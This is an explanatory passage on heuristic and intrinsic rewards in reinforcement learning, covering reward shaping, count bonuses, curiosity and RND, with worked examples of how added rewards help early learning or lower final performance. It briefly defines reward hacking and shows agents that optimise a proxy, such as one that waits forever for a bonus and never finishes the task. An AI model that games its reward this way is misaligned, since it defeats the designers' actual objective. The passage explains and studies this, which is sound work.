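# Heuristic and intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning: final performance and the risk of optimising a proxy

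## What are heuristic rewards and intrinsic rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward that defines the task is often sparse, meaning it is zero on almost every step and positive only when the agent succeeds. An agent that starts out acting at random may never reach such a reward, so designers add a second one that the agent can receive before it succeeds. If a person writes this added reward from knowledge of the task, such as a reward for moving closer to the goal, it is called a heuristic reward. If the training program computes it from the agent's own experience, such as a reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen, it is called an intrinsic reward, an exploration bonus or curiosity.

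Researchers often call the use of heuristic rewards "reward shaping", a term from animal training. B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot by feeding them first for turning towards it, then only for approaching it, and finally only for touching it. Early work on intrinsic rewards includes Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for agents with built-in curiosity, published in 1991. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ algorithm, from the same year as Schmidhuber's designs, with the first exploration bonus.

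### A robot arm and a cabinet

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) uses a task from the robot simulator Isaac Gym in which a robot arm has to pull open a cabinet drawer. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, which includes the positions of the arm and the drawer, and picks an action $a_t$, a set of commands to the motors. It picks actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives a probability to each possible action in every state. The simulator responds with the next state and a task reward $r_t$, which many papers call the extrinsic reward. In this task, $r_t$ is 1 if the drawer has opened past a threshold and 0 otherwise.

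The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counted for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, so the expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the randomness in the policy and, sometimes, in the environment.

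A training algorithm runs the policy many times, estimates which actions led to a higher return than usual, and makes those actions more probable. If the arm never opens the drawer, every attempt has a return of zero, so the algorithm has no basis for making one action more probable than another.

### The mixed objective

The usual remedy is to train on a weighted sum. If $f_t$ is the added reward at step $t$, the agent maximises

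$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \lambda f_t\right)\right],$$

where the weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the added reward counts. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, write the objective this way for intrinsic rewards, and Lee and colleagues write an equivalent one for heuristic rewards. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back the original task.

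The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of $f$, since doubling $f$ and halving $\lambda$ leaves their product unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that the best weight differs from task to task, and they argue that it can also change during training. Some formulations therefore let $\lambda$ vary. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a scaling factor that can decay with time. The standard Isaac Gym baseline instead drops $r$ and trains on the heuristic reward alone.

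### How a person writes a heuristic reward

A heuristic reward can combine many terms, as the one for the cabinet task does. Lee and colleagues print its code, which adds up the terms in the following table at every step. Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the drawer handle and $x$ is how far the drawer has opened, both in the simulator's units.

| Term | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
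| Distance | $\left(1/(1+d^2)\right)^2$, doubled once $d \leq 0.02$ |
| Orientation | up to 1, when the gripper lines up with the drawer |
| Grip | 0.5 when one finger is above the handle and the other below |
| Finger distance | more as each finger gets closer to the handle, given that grip |
| Opening | $x$, or $1.5x$ with the fingers around the handle |
| Action penalty | minus the sum of the squared motor commands |
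| Subgoals | 0.5 once $x > 0.01$; with the fingers around the handle, another 0.5 once $x > 0.2$ and another 1 once $x > 0.39$ |

Each term except the subgoal rewards has its own weight. If a finger reaches too far past the handle, a rule replaces the whole sum with −1 to prevent "bad style", according to a comment in the code.

The distance term alone is 0.25 at $d = 1$, 0.64 at $d = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $d = 0.1$, so the arm gets usable feedback from its first movements. The last subgoal is at $x = 0.39$, the same threshold that triggers the task reward. But the code also rewards a particular grip, so an arm that opened the drawer with a different one would earn the full task reward but miss 1.5 of the 2 points available for subgoals.

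Heuristic rewards for walking robots are similar. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the task reward is progress towards a target. The heuristic reward includes that progress and adds 0.5 for every step without a fall, bonuses for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for using energy and pushing joints to their limits. Designers add these terms even though the task reward isn't sparse. One restricted form of heuristic reward depends only on changes in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, and this form has its own theory.

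### How a program computes an intrinsic reward

The next three rewards would be defined the same way for a cabinet, a maze or a video game. Each is an estimate of how unfamiliar something is to the agent.

**Visit counts.** The simplest method keeps a table of how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. If that count is $n(s,a)$, the bonus is

$$f = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

with $\beta$ a constant. The hundredth visit pays a tenth of what the first one did. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trace this bonus to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008 and explain the square root: statistical uncertainty about a state and action shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn there. A bonus that fades as $1/n$ fades too fast. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no algorithm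 based on one can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

Counting fails when states hardly ever repeat, as with camera images or the exact joint angles of an arm, because nearly every count stays at zero or one. *#Exploration* (2016) gets around this with a hash function, which maps many similar states to one code, and counts the codes. Bellemare and colleagues instead fit a model that assigns a probability to each image. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with $\hat{N}$ sightings of this image among $\hat{n}$ in total, then $\rho = \hat{N}/\hat{n}$ and $\rho' = (\hat{N}+1)/(\hat{n}+1)$. Solving the two equations gives a "pseudo-count":

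$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

An image whose probability rises from 1/10 to 1/7 has a pseudo-count of 2, even if the agent has never seen that exact image. In experiments on Atari video games, the bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for an entirely new image and about 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100.

**The Intrinsic Curiosity Module.** A different approach pays the agent when a model fails to predict what its action will do. The obvious version predicts the next camera image pixel by pixel, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain why that goes wrong. Leaves moving in a breeze are nearly impossible to predict, so an agent could collect reward forever by watching a tree. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) makes its predictions about a compressed description of the state, in three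 steps:

1. An encoder network turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$. An inverse model receives $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action $a_t$ came between them. Training the encoder and the inverse model together on this guess pushes $\phi$ to keep what helps to identify the action. Leaves don't help, so nothing pushes $\phi$ to describe them.
2. A forward model receives $\phi(s_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next description, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$.
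3. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of that prediction, times a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$f_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2.$$

In the cabinet task, this reward would probably jump when the gripper first moves the drawer, because a forward model trained only on free movement has no examples of what happens next. The encoder $\phi$ can also discard too much. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that $\phi$ may omit features that matter to the agent but that the agent can't immediately affect.

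**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, do without a model of what actions do. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks that both take in the agent's observation $x$. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $\hat{g}$ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the remaining error:

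$$f = \left\lVert \hat{g}(x) - g(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

The target's output is meaningless in itself. The method works because a network's error tends to be low on inputs similar to those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign of an unfamiliar observation. The RND team tested this on images of handwritten digits by training a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varying the share of the other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

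Besides unfamiliarity, prediction error can come from random outcomes or from a model too limited to represent the right answer. RND removes both causes because its target always gives the same output for the same input, and its predictor can have an architecture capable of matching the target. The method also differs slightly from the mixed objective above. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread to keep its scale comparable between games. They also let the bonus count beyond a "game over", and in their larger runs they discount it with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the game score with 0.999.

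### Two differences, and some borderline cases

The two kinds of reward differ in what they contain and how they change over time. The cabinet reward encodes where the handle is, how to grip it and which way the drawer moves. That knowledge can be wrong. When Lee and colleagues had twelve graduate students write rewards for the same task, two of the resulting rewards had the sign of the distance term reversed and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A count bonus or RND contains almost no knowledge about the task.

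Task knowledge can still enter through the set-up. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game because a constant reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score in some Atari games, including Breakout.

The heuristic reward for a given state and action usually stays the same however often the agent encounters them. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's history and usually shrinks as the agent gains experience. The Dyna-Q+ bonus, however, grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action, so it recovers while the action goes untried. A reward for surprise may not shrink at all where outcomes are random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can keep a randomly changing display switched on. The expected reward for surprise equals the entropy of the agent's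 forecast, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. An agent that already knows the exact odds therefore keeps receiving the reward, which for a fair coin would be one bit per toss indefinitely.

Several kinds of reward fit neither description well:

- *Learned rewards.* The ExploRS method in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) combines a count bonus with a second reward that the program adjusts during training in order to speed up learning of the task. The method calls this second part intrinsic, and no person writes it, yet it comes to carry information about the task.
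- *Empowerment.* This reward measures how much influence the agent's actions have over its future states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates rewards for learning about the world from rewards for control and skill, and empowerment belongs with the latter. It needs no knowledge of the task, but it has no particular reason to fade, since a state that leaves many options open continues to do so however often the agent returns.
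- *Hand-picked novelty.* Some work on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge builds exploration bonuses by hand from the game's internal memory. The agent still earns them by exploring, but a person has decided what counts as new.

Some researchers don't separate heuristic from intrinsic rewards. Lee and colleagues note that exploration bonuses can count as heuristic rewards, and Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, call both kinds pseudo-rewards. Their framework treats the agent's knowledge as part of its state. The value of a situation then splits into the value of the information gathered and the value of the physical position, and an added reward can encourage either. This helps show what the two kinds have in common, but for predicting how training will go, it still matters a lot whether $f$ contains a person's beliefs about the task and whether it fades.

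### Measuring success

Early learning speed is the amount of experience, in time steps or game frames, that an agent needs to reach a given level of task reward. Final performance is the task reward the policy collects at the end of training. An added reward that speeds up early learning can still lead to worse final performance. For example, with one added reward the arm might open the drawer in eight attempts out of ten after a short time and never improve on that, while with another it might take five times as long and end at ten out of ten. Final performance should also be an average rather than a best case. One RND experiment on Montezuma's Revenge reached a mean score of 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames, and its best single score was 17,500.

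Both measures exclude the added reward, even though the agent trained on it. Chen and colleagues measure performance by extrinsic reward only, and so do Burda and colleagues in their curiosity study, where the agents never received the game score during training. Including $f$ would make the totals hard to interpret. Doubling $\lambda$ would raise the total without any change in behaviour, and totals for two different added rewards would be in different units. With an intrinsic reward, the total could fall while the agent got better at the task, because fewer things were new to it.

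Task reward is itself only a proxy for what the designer wants. The cabinet task gives a reward of 1 when the drawer passes the threshold, whether the arm slid it open or wrenched it. Detecting reward hacking, in which an agent raises its training reward while doing worse on the objective that reward is meant to represent, can therefore require looking at the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

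## Why does each kind speed up early learning?

Without an added reward, an agent reaches a sparse reward only by chance. A corridor with cells numbered from 0 to $N$ illustrates how long that takes. The agent starts in cell 0, at the left wall, and the only task reward is in cell $N$. An untrained agent steps left or right with equal probability, except at the wall, where it always steps right.

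Let $T_k$ be the average number of steps between the first arrival in cell $k$ and the first arrival in cell $k+1$. At the wall, $T_0 = 1$. In any other cell the agent takes one step, and half the time that step goes left, so the agent has to get back to cell $k$ and start again:

$$T_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(T_{k-1} + T_k\right), \quad\text{so}\quad T_k = T_{k-1} + 2 = 2k+1.$$

The sum of $T_0$ to $T_{N-1}$ is $N^2$. With $N = 50$, the agent needs 2,500 steps on average, including 99 for the last cell, while a direct walk takes 50.

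A heuristic reward could give the agent 1 for every step towards the goal and −1 for every step away. The agent then gets feedback on every step, so it can learn that right is better than left long before it reaches the goal. Even a very simple agent does well, such as one that remembers the latest reward for each action in each cell, counts untried actions as zero and picks the action with the higher number. It makes at most one wrong move per cell, and each adds two steps, so it reaches the goal within 50 + 2 × 49 = 148 steps.

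A count bonus makes unvisited cells attractive, and in this corridor they all happen to lie to the right. An agent that always heads for the nearest unvisited cell therefore walks straight to the goal in 50 steps, but it has to look ahead to do this. Suppose the agent considers only the next bonus, picking the action it has tried less often in its current cell and going left when there is a tie. It then walks all the way back to the wall before entering each new cell, and takes exactly $N^2$ steps to reach the goal, no better than chance. The distance reward works even with $\gamma = 0$, but with a count bonus the agent may need to value bonuses many steps away.

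### Shortening the horizon

Looking ahead is expensive. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the experience an algorithm needs grows with the square of the planning horizon or faster. Their method, HuRL, uses a heuristic to shorten that horizon. The designer supplies a function $h(s)$, a guess at the return the agent could still collect from state $s$. HuRL then changes both the reward and the discount factor:

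$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-m)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right], \qquad \tilde\gamma = m\gamma,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $m$, between 0 and 1, is a mixing coefficient. (The original notation for $m$ is $\lambda$, but it isn't the weight $\lambda$ of the mixed objective.) The smaller discount factor removes most of the distant future from the agent's calculation, and the $h$ term puts back a guess at what that future is worth.

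Setting $m = 1$ leaves the original task unchanged, while with $m = 0$ the agent only has to pick the action with the best immediate reward, which includes the guess about the next state. An intermediate value of $m = 0.5$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives $\tilde\gamma = 0.495$, which cuts the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 steps to about two. In the corridor, setting $h$ to minus the distance from the goal makes every step right look better than every step left, so looking two steps ahead is enough.

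The agent acts in the unchanged environment and records each transition. HuRL adds $(1-m)\gamma h(s')$ to the recorded reward and trains the agent on the result with discount $\tilde\gamma$. It raises $m$ towards 1 as the agent gains experience, so the agent relies on the guess mostly at the start.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate how good the guess has to be with a chain of ten states. A small reward lies close by on the left. On the right, the agent has to accept a penalty before it reaches a better return. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the best policy always goes right, but halving the discount factor with no heuristic makes the agent settle for the small reward on the left. They then try two heuristics:

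- The expected return of an agent that moves at random. This is a poor estimate in absolute terms, but it rises and falls along the chain much as the true values do. HuRL finds the best policy with it even at $m = 0.5$.
- The expected return of the short-sighted agent that goes left. From the starting state, this agent does better than the random one. As a heuristic it is worse, and at $m = 0.5$ HuRL fails to find the best policy.

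Adding a constant to $h$ makes no difference, so what the guess needs to get right is how states compare with each other. Cheng and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result, which splits a policy's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. One part, the regret, comes from not having solved the shortened problem perfectly. The other, the bias, comes from having solved the shortened problem in place of the real one. Lowering $m$ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience but leaves more room for bias. If $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimal values everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

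$$\frac{(1-m\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$ that comes to about $30\varepsilon$, so small errors in the guess could matter a lot. A perfect guess gives no bias at any $m$.

This account also explains why adding a sensible heuristic reward doesn't always speed up training. If the algorithm keeps its original discount factor, it still estimates consequences a hundred steps away, even when the next reward would be enough to choose well. Cheng and colleagues make this argument about potential-based shaping, which changes the reward but not the discount. In their sparse robot-reaching task, shaping struggled where HuRL learned. Their theorem doesn't quantify the samples saved, because that depends on how much the underlying algorithm gains from a shorter horizon.

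### Ruling out parts of the state space

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, do derive a bound on the cost of learning, and in their analysis much of the saving comes from places the agent can stop exploring. They consider tasks with finitely many states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps, under three assumptions:

1. The designer supplies a guess $\tilde V(s)$ at the optimal value $V^*(s)$ of each state, and there is a factor $\kappa \geq 1$ such that $V^*(s) \leq \kappa\tilde V(s)$ everywhere. A small $\kappa$ means that the guess is never far too low.
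2. The task reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
3. A state reachable at one time step of an episode isn't reachable at any other. Including the time in the state guarantees this, but multiplies the number of states.

Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, builds on UCBVI, which estimates how the environment behaves and plans with a count bonus. UCBVI-Shaped assumes the task reward function is known and uses the guess in two places. The bonus becomes roughly $\tilde V/\sqrt{n}$, so it is smaller where the guess is lower, and the agent spends less time on unpromising states. The algorithm also caps its estimate of each state's value at $\kappa\tilde V(s)$. If an action's capped estimate is below what the agent could get by acting well, the agent soon stops taking that action. It then never returns to states it can reach only through such actions.

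The result bounds the total regret, here the sum over $T$ episodes of the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent's policy achieves. In simplified form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\!\left(B\log\frac{T}{\delta} + \text{Regret}_{\text{UCBVI}}(S_{\text{remain}}, A, T)\right).$$

$S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the guess can't rule out, $A$ is the set of actions, and $B$ depends on the task and the guess but not on $T$. Over a long run the second term dominates. It grows with $\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,T}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks with $\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|/T}$. If the guess rules out half the states, the agent needs about half as many episodes for the same guarantee. The bound also replaces one factor of $H$ with $\kappa$ times the largest guessed value, which helps when the values are much smaller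 than $H$.

A longer corridor illustrates the point about ruled-out states. The agent starts in the middle, with the goal 50 steps to the left and a dead end 50 steps to the right. A random walk takes $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ steps on average to reach the goal. An agent that heads for the nearest unvisited cell takes 50 steps if it goes left first and 150 if it goes right first. A distance reward favours left from the start.

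Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on small mazes. Their algorithm beat plain UCBVI by much more in a double corridor, where half the cells were irrelevant, than in a single one, where every route led towards the goal. Capping the values generally helped more than scaling the bonus. Guesses with $\kappa = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 1.5$ performed about equally well, but very loose ones did worse.

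These conditions are favourable for a heuristic. Gupta and colleagues built each guess by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, which a designer facing a new task can't do. The algorithm also doesn't add the guess to the task reward, as a designer would with the cabinet reward. The theorem shows that knowledge of the task can save samples when an algorithm uses it carefully, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum of rewards will save as many.

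### What intrinsic rewards add to random search

An intrinsic reward doesn't let an agent rule out the wrong half of a maze. Gupta and colleagues note that, in the worst case, even the best general-purpose exploration methods have to visit every state at least once. Intrinsic rewards speed up early learning relative to random search, which can take far more than $N^2$ steps.

Suppose that in the first corridor a wrong step sends the agent back to cell 0. An agent that chooses at random must be right 50 times in a row to succeed, which takes $2^{51} - 2$ steps on average, or about two million billion. An agent that remembers what it has tried and heads for the nearest untried action also knows nothing about the goal, but it needs at most 1,325 steps because it doesn't repeat its mistakes. That total consists of 50 correct steps, one wrong step in each cell, and the walk back to that cell after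 each mistake.

Real agents have to get this behaviour out of a neural network, and often see only part of their surroundings. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle rooms on a grid. They trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and compared PPO on its own with PPO plus each of these:

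- *State count*, a count bonus on the agent's observations.
- *The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM)*, the prediction-error reward described earlier.
- *Maximum entropy*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions.
- *DIAYN*, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which trains a set of skills and rewards the agent for reaching states that make it easy to tell which skill it is using.

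Each method trained for 40 million frames, with five random seeds. DIAYN trained only its skills for the first 25 million frames, then trained on the task for the remaining 15 million. The agent saw only a 7 × 7 patch of cells in front of it, either as a grid of codes for object type, colour and status or as a small colour image.

DoorKey was the hardest of the four tasks. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square, and only reaching the square earns a reward. The table below shows the average number of frames, in thousands, that each method took to find this reward for the first, second and third time. The fine-tuning figures for DIAYN exclude its pretraining.

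| Method | Grid, 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Image, 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,242 | 2,277 | 3,187 | 31 | 49 | 76 |
| State count | 496 | 558 | 783 | 93 | 116 | 144 |
| ICM | 1,089 | 1,288 | 1,684 | 445 | 655 | 714 |
| Maximum entropy | 595 | 1,067 | 3,301 | 27 | 101 | 125 |
| DIAYN, fine-tuning | 2,087 | 2,222 | 2,517 | never | never | never |

The image version used a smaller room (8 × 8 instead of 16 × 16), so only the rankings are comparable between the two halves.

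With grid input, agents trained with state counts found the reward first and returned to it fastest. Agents trained with maximum entropy first found it nearly as quickly, but then needed another 2.7 million frames to find it a third time, compared with about 290,000 for state counts. Kayal and colleagues take this as a sign that the type of intrinsic reward affects how well the agent learns which of its actions led to success. The mechanism seems plausible to me, because a reward for random action keeps pushing the policy away from the exact sequence that worked.

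The advantage was much smaller where the reward was easy to find. In an empty room, PPO alone found it after about 15,000 frames and PPO with state counts after 18,000. In a task with a red and a blue door, both took about 13,000. State counts helped again in FourRooms, where the agent has to search four connected rooms. PPO with state counts found the reward for the third time after 52,000 frames, compared with 150,000 for PPO alone. DIAYN found the reward in FourRooms after 2,000 frames of pretraining, but never found the reward in DoorKey during pretraining.

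Image input changed the ranking. In DoorKey, PPO alone now beat state counts and ICM on all three discoveries, and in the two-door task it reached a third discovery fastest. In FourRooms, however, all the intrinsic rewards except DIAYN's pretraining phase reached a third discovery sooner than PPO alone. The experiment counted images by hashing them to 16-bit codes, of which there are 65,536. Kayal and colleagues suggest that codes this coarse miss important details, such as where the key is, and that ICM has similar trouble extracting useful features from pixels. Maximum entropy depends less on recognising states, and it held up better.

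Neither ranking is very secure. On grid-input DoorKey, the first discovery took 496,000 frames with state counts (standard deviation 550,000) and 595,000 with maximum entropy (standard deviation 697,000), so five runs are too few to show which is faster. Kayal and colleagues also reused the weights from the grid experiments for the image experiments, so some of the poor results on images may come from badly set weights. There is better evidence that a novelty reward helps when random actions rarely reach the goal and the program can recognise what is new.

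### Two gaps in the agent's knowledge

The corridors suggest that the two kinds of reward make up for different things the agent lacks. Lidayan and colleagues make this precise. Let $V(s, I)$ be the expected return of an ideal learner that is in state $s$ and has gathered information $I$, and let $I_0$ be what it knew at the start. Then

$$V(s,I) = \underbrace{V(s,I) - V(s,I_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V(s,I_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

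The value of opportunity is what being in state $s$ would be worth to a learner with no experience yet. The value of information is how much the learner's experience changes that value.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 every time, and crawling to a neighbouring bush costs 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but in 10% of cases the bush is better. To put numbers on the choice, suppose that a good bush gives 100 per meal and a bad one nothing, that crawling back also costs 5, and that $\gamma = 0.95$. Staying on the weed forever is worth $21/(1-0.95) = 420$. Trying the bush, and returning if it is empty, is worth

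$$-5 + 0.1(0.95)(2000) + 0.9\left(0.95^3(420) - 0.95^2(5)\right) \approx 505.$$

The caterpillar should explore, even though the bush will probably be empty. With a much smaller $\gamma$ it should stay and eat, because the better meals would come too late to count for much.

Many common algorithms would get this wrong because they choose actions as if they would follow the same policy whatever they found out. They therefore compare staying on the weed with moving to the bush for good, which is worth only $-5 + 190 = 185$. This comparison leaves out the option of going back, which provides most of the reason to try the bush. An intrinsic reward for visiting somewhere new can make up for that omission. After one good meal on the bush, being there is worth 2,000, compared with about 537 before the caterpillar had tasted anything, so the value of information is about 1,463.

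If the bush were instead always better, the caterpillar would have nothing to find out, and an ideal learner would go straight there. But a newly initialised neural network doesn't contain this fact, which can be hard to program in directly. A heuristic reward for approaching the bush supplies that information by correcting the agent's estimate of the value of opportunity. The distance reward in the corridor does the same. A count bonus would also get the caterpillar to the bush eventually, but it would reward visiting any other unfamiliar plant just as much.

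Heuristic penalties fit the same scheme. An untrained agent may overestimate the value of a dangerous state, and a penalty for pushing a robot's joints to their limits lowers that estimate before the robot damages itself. Some rewards correct both gaps. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gets a bonus the first time it chops wood. The agent has then learned how to collect wood, which it will need again, and is one step closer to the pickaxe it needs to mine a diamond. A bonus for first picking up the key in DoorKey would work similarly.

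## Why can an agent end up worse at the task than it could have been?

An added reward can lower an agent's final performance in three ways:

- *A changed optimum.* The policy that collects the most combined reward isn't the one that does the task best, so an agent that optimises perfectly will still do the task badly.
- *A local optimum.* The best policy is the same as before, but training settles on a worse one because every small change to it lowers the combined reward.
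- *Lost time.* The agent would eventually learn the task, but it spends so much of its training collecting the added reward that training ends first.

The remedy depends on the cause. Longer training compensates for lost training time but doesn't correct a changed optimum. Removing the added reward partway through training does correct it, provided the agent still explores enough to find the better policy. An agent in a local optimum may stay there even after the added reward is removed.

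### An agent that can wait

A task with only two actions can produce all three. At each step the agent can finish, which gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives an added reward of $b$ (with the weight $\lambda$ already included). The discount factor is 0.9. Finishing now gives a return of 10, and waiting one step before finishing gives $b + 0.9 \times 10 = b + 9$, so waiting gives the higher return whenever $b$ is more than 1.

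Suppose $b$ is a heuristic reward of 1.2, perhaps for staying upright. It is the same at every step, so if waiting is better at one step, it is better at every step. Waiting forever is worth $1.2/(1-0.9) = 12$, and the best policy never finishes, so its task return is zero. More training would not correct this, because it would only make the agent wait more reliably.

Now suppose $b$ is a count bonus of $5/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to the waiting state. The bonus is 5 on the first visit, 2.5 on the fourth and 1.25 on the sixteenth. On the 25th visit it falls to 1, so waiting is no better than finishing, and after that it is worse. The agent waits for 24 steps and then does the task as well as it would have without the bonus.

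How long a fading bonus keeps the agent waiting depends heavily on the discount factor $\gamma$ and the bonus's weight. For a finishing reward $R$, the agent waits while $b > (1-\gamma)R$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this threshold from 1 to 0.1, and the same count bonus stays above it until the 2,500th visit. Multiplying the weight by ten instead has the same effect, because the number of visits before the bonus falls to the threshold grows with the square of the weight. If training stopped after 1,000 visits in either case, the agent would still be waiting, and its score would look the same as that of the agent with the constant reward.

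The count also has to carry over from one episode to the next. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a family of "episodic" bonuses that reward novelty only within the current episode. If the count restarted each time, the agent would wait 24 steps in every episode, however long it trained. Its discounted task return would be $10 \times 0.9^{24}$, or about 0.8.

A small change to the example produces a local optimum. Let the heuristic reward be 0.9, so that waiting forever is worth 9 and finishing is the best policy again. Suppose also that finishing takes a delicate manoeuvre, and that a failed attempt ends the episode with nothing. An agent that succeeds half the time gets an average of 5 by trying and 9 by waiting. Training therefore makes attempts rarer, so the agent gets less practice. Attempts only become worthwhile once it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Without the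 heuristic reward, waiting would be worth nothing, and even an attempt with a 10% chance of success would be better.

### Heuristic rewards that point the wrong way

Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a heuristic that limits performance. A designer wants a humanoid robot to walk fast and adds a reward for walking like a human. The added reward might prevent the robot from discovering a faster gait that looks nothing like a human's.

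Suppose the task reward is the robot's speed in metres per second. A human-like gait reaches 3 and earns a style reward of 1, while an odd-looking gait reaches 4 and earns no style reward. If the style reward is weighted by $\lambda$, the totals are $3 + \lambda$ and 4, so the human-like gait has the higher total whenever $\lambda$ is more than 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the faster gait has the higher total, but the robot may still not find it if the gaits in between are slow and look wrong. Either way, the designer sees a robot that walks well and may have no reason to suspect that a faster gait exists.

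Distance rewards have a similar problem when something is in the way. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) describes a maze in which a wall separates the agent from the goal and the reward is based on the straight-line distance between them. The agent can get stuck at the wall, because going around it means moving away from the goal first.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, explain why this is a local optimum. They consider a reward that depends only on the state $s_T$ in which an episode ends:

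$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s_T, g) \leq \delta, \\ -d(s_T, g) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d(s_T,g)$ is the distance to the goal $g$ and $\delta$ is how close counts as success. The reward is positive only at the goal, so the goal is still the best place to end up. But an agent that stops at the wall, one metre from the goal, scores −1, while one that gets halfway around the wall before time runs out might be three metres away and score −3. Trott and colleagues call a local optimum stable if there is a range of policies from which further training always leads to it.

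In their example, the agent is a point that moves along a bent circular track for five steps per episode. When trained on the distance reward, it settles at a spot that is close to the goal in a straight line, but it would have to move further away from the goal to reach it. When they add a hand-made reward for avoiding that spot, the agent quickly learns to reach the goal. They also found that PPO with a distance reward never reached the goal in a walled maze.

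A better measure of distance would avoid the trap. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* argues for counting how many actions the agent needs to reach the goal. Every step around the wall then counts as progress, but a designer would need to know a lot about the maze to calculate this number. The same paper fades out the heuristic reward by multiplying it by $(H-I)/H$ after $I$ of $H$ episodes. Fading would undo any change the heuristic reward made to the optimal policy, but the agent might stay stuck at the wall, because it would be left with the original sparse reward and a policy that heads for the wall.

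### How much error can training tolerate?

The wall makes the heuristic wrong in the same place every time. Other heuristics, such as one that relies on answers from a language model, are wrong only some of the time. In *Navigating Errors*, Edmondson and Petrick (2025) tested how often a heuristic can be wrong before four common algorithms stop learning.

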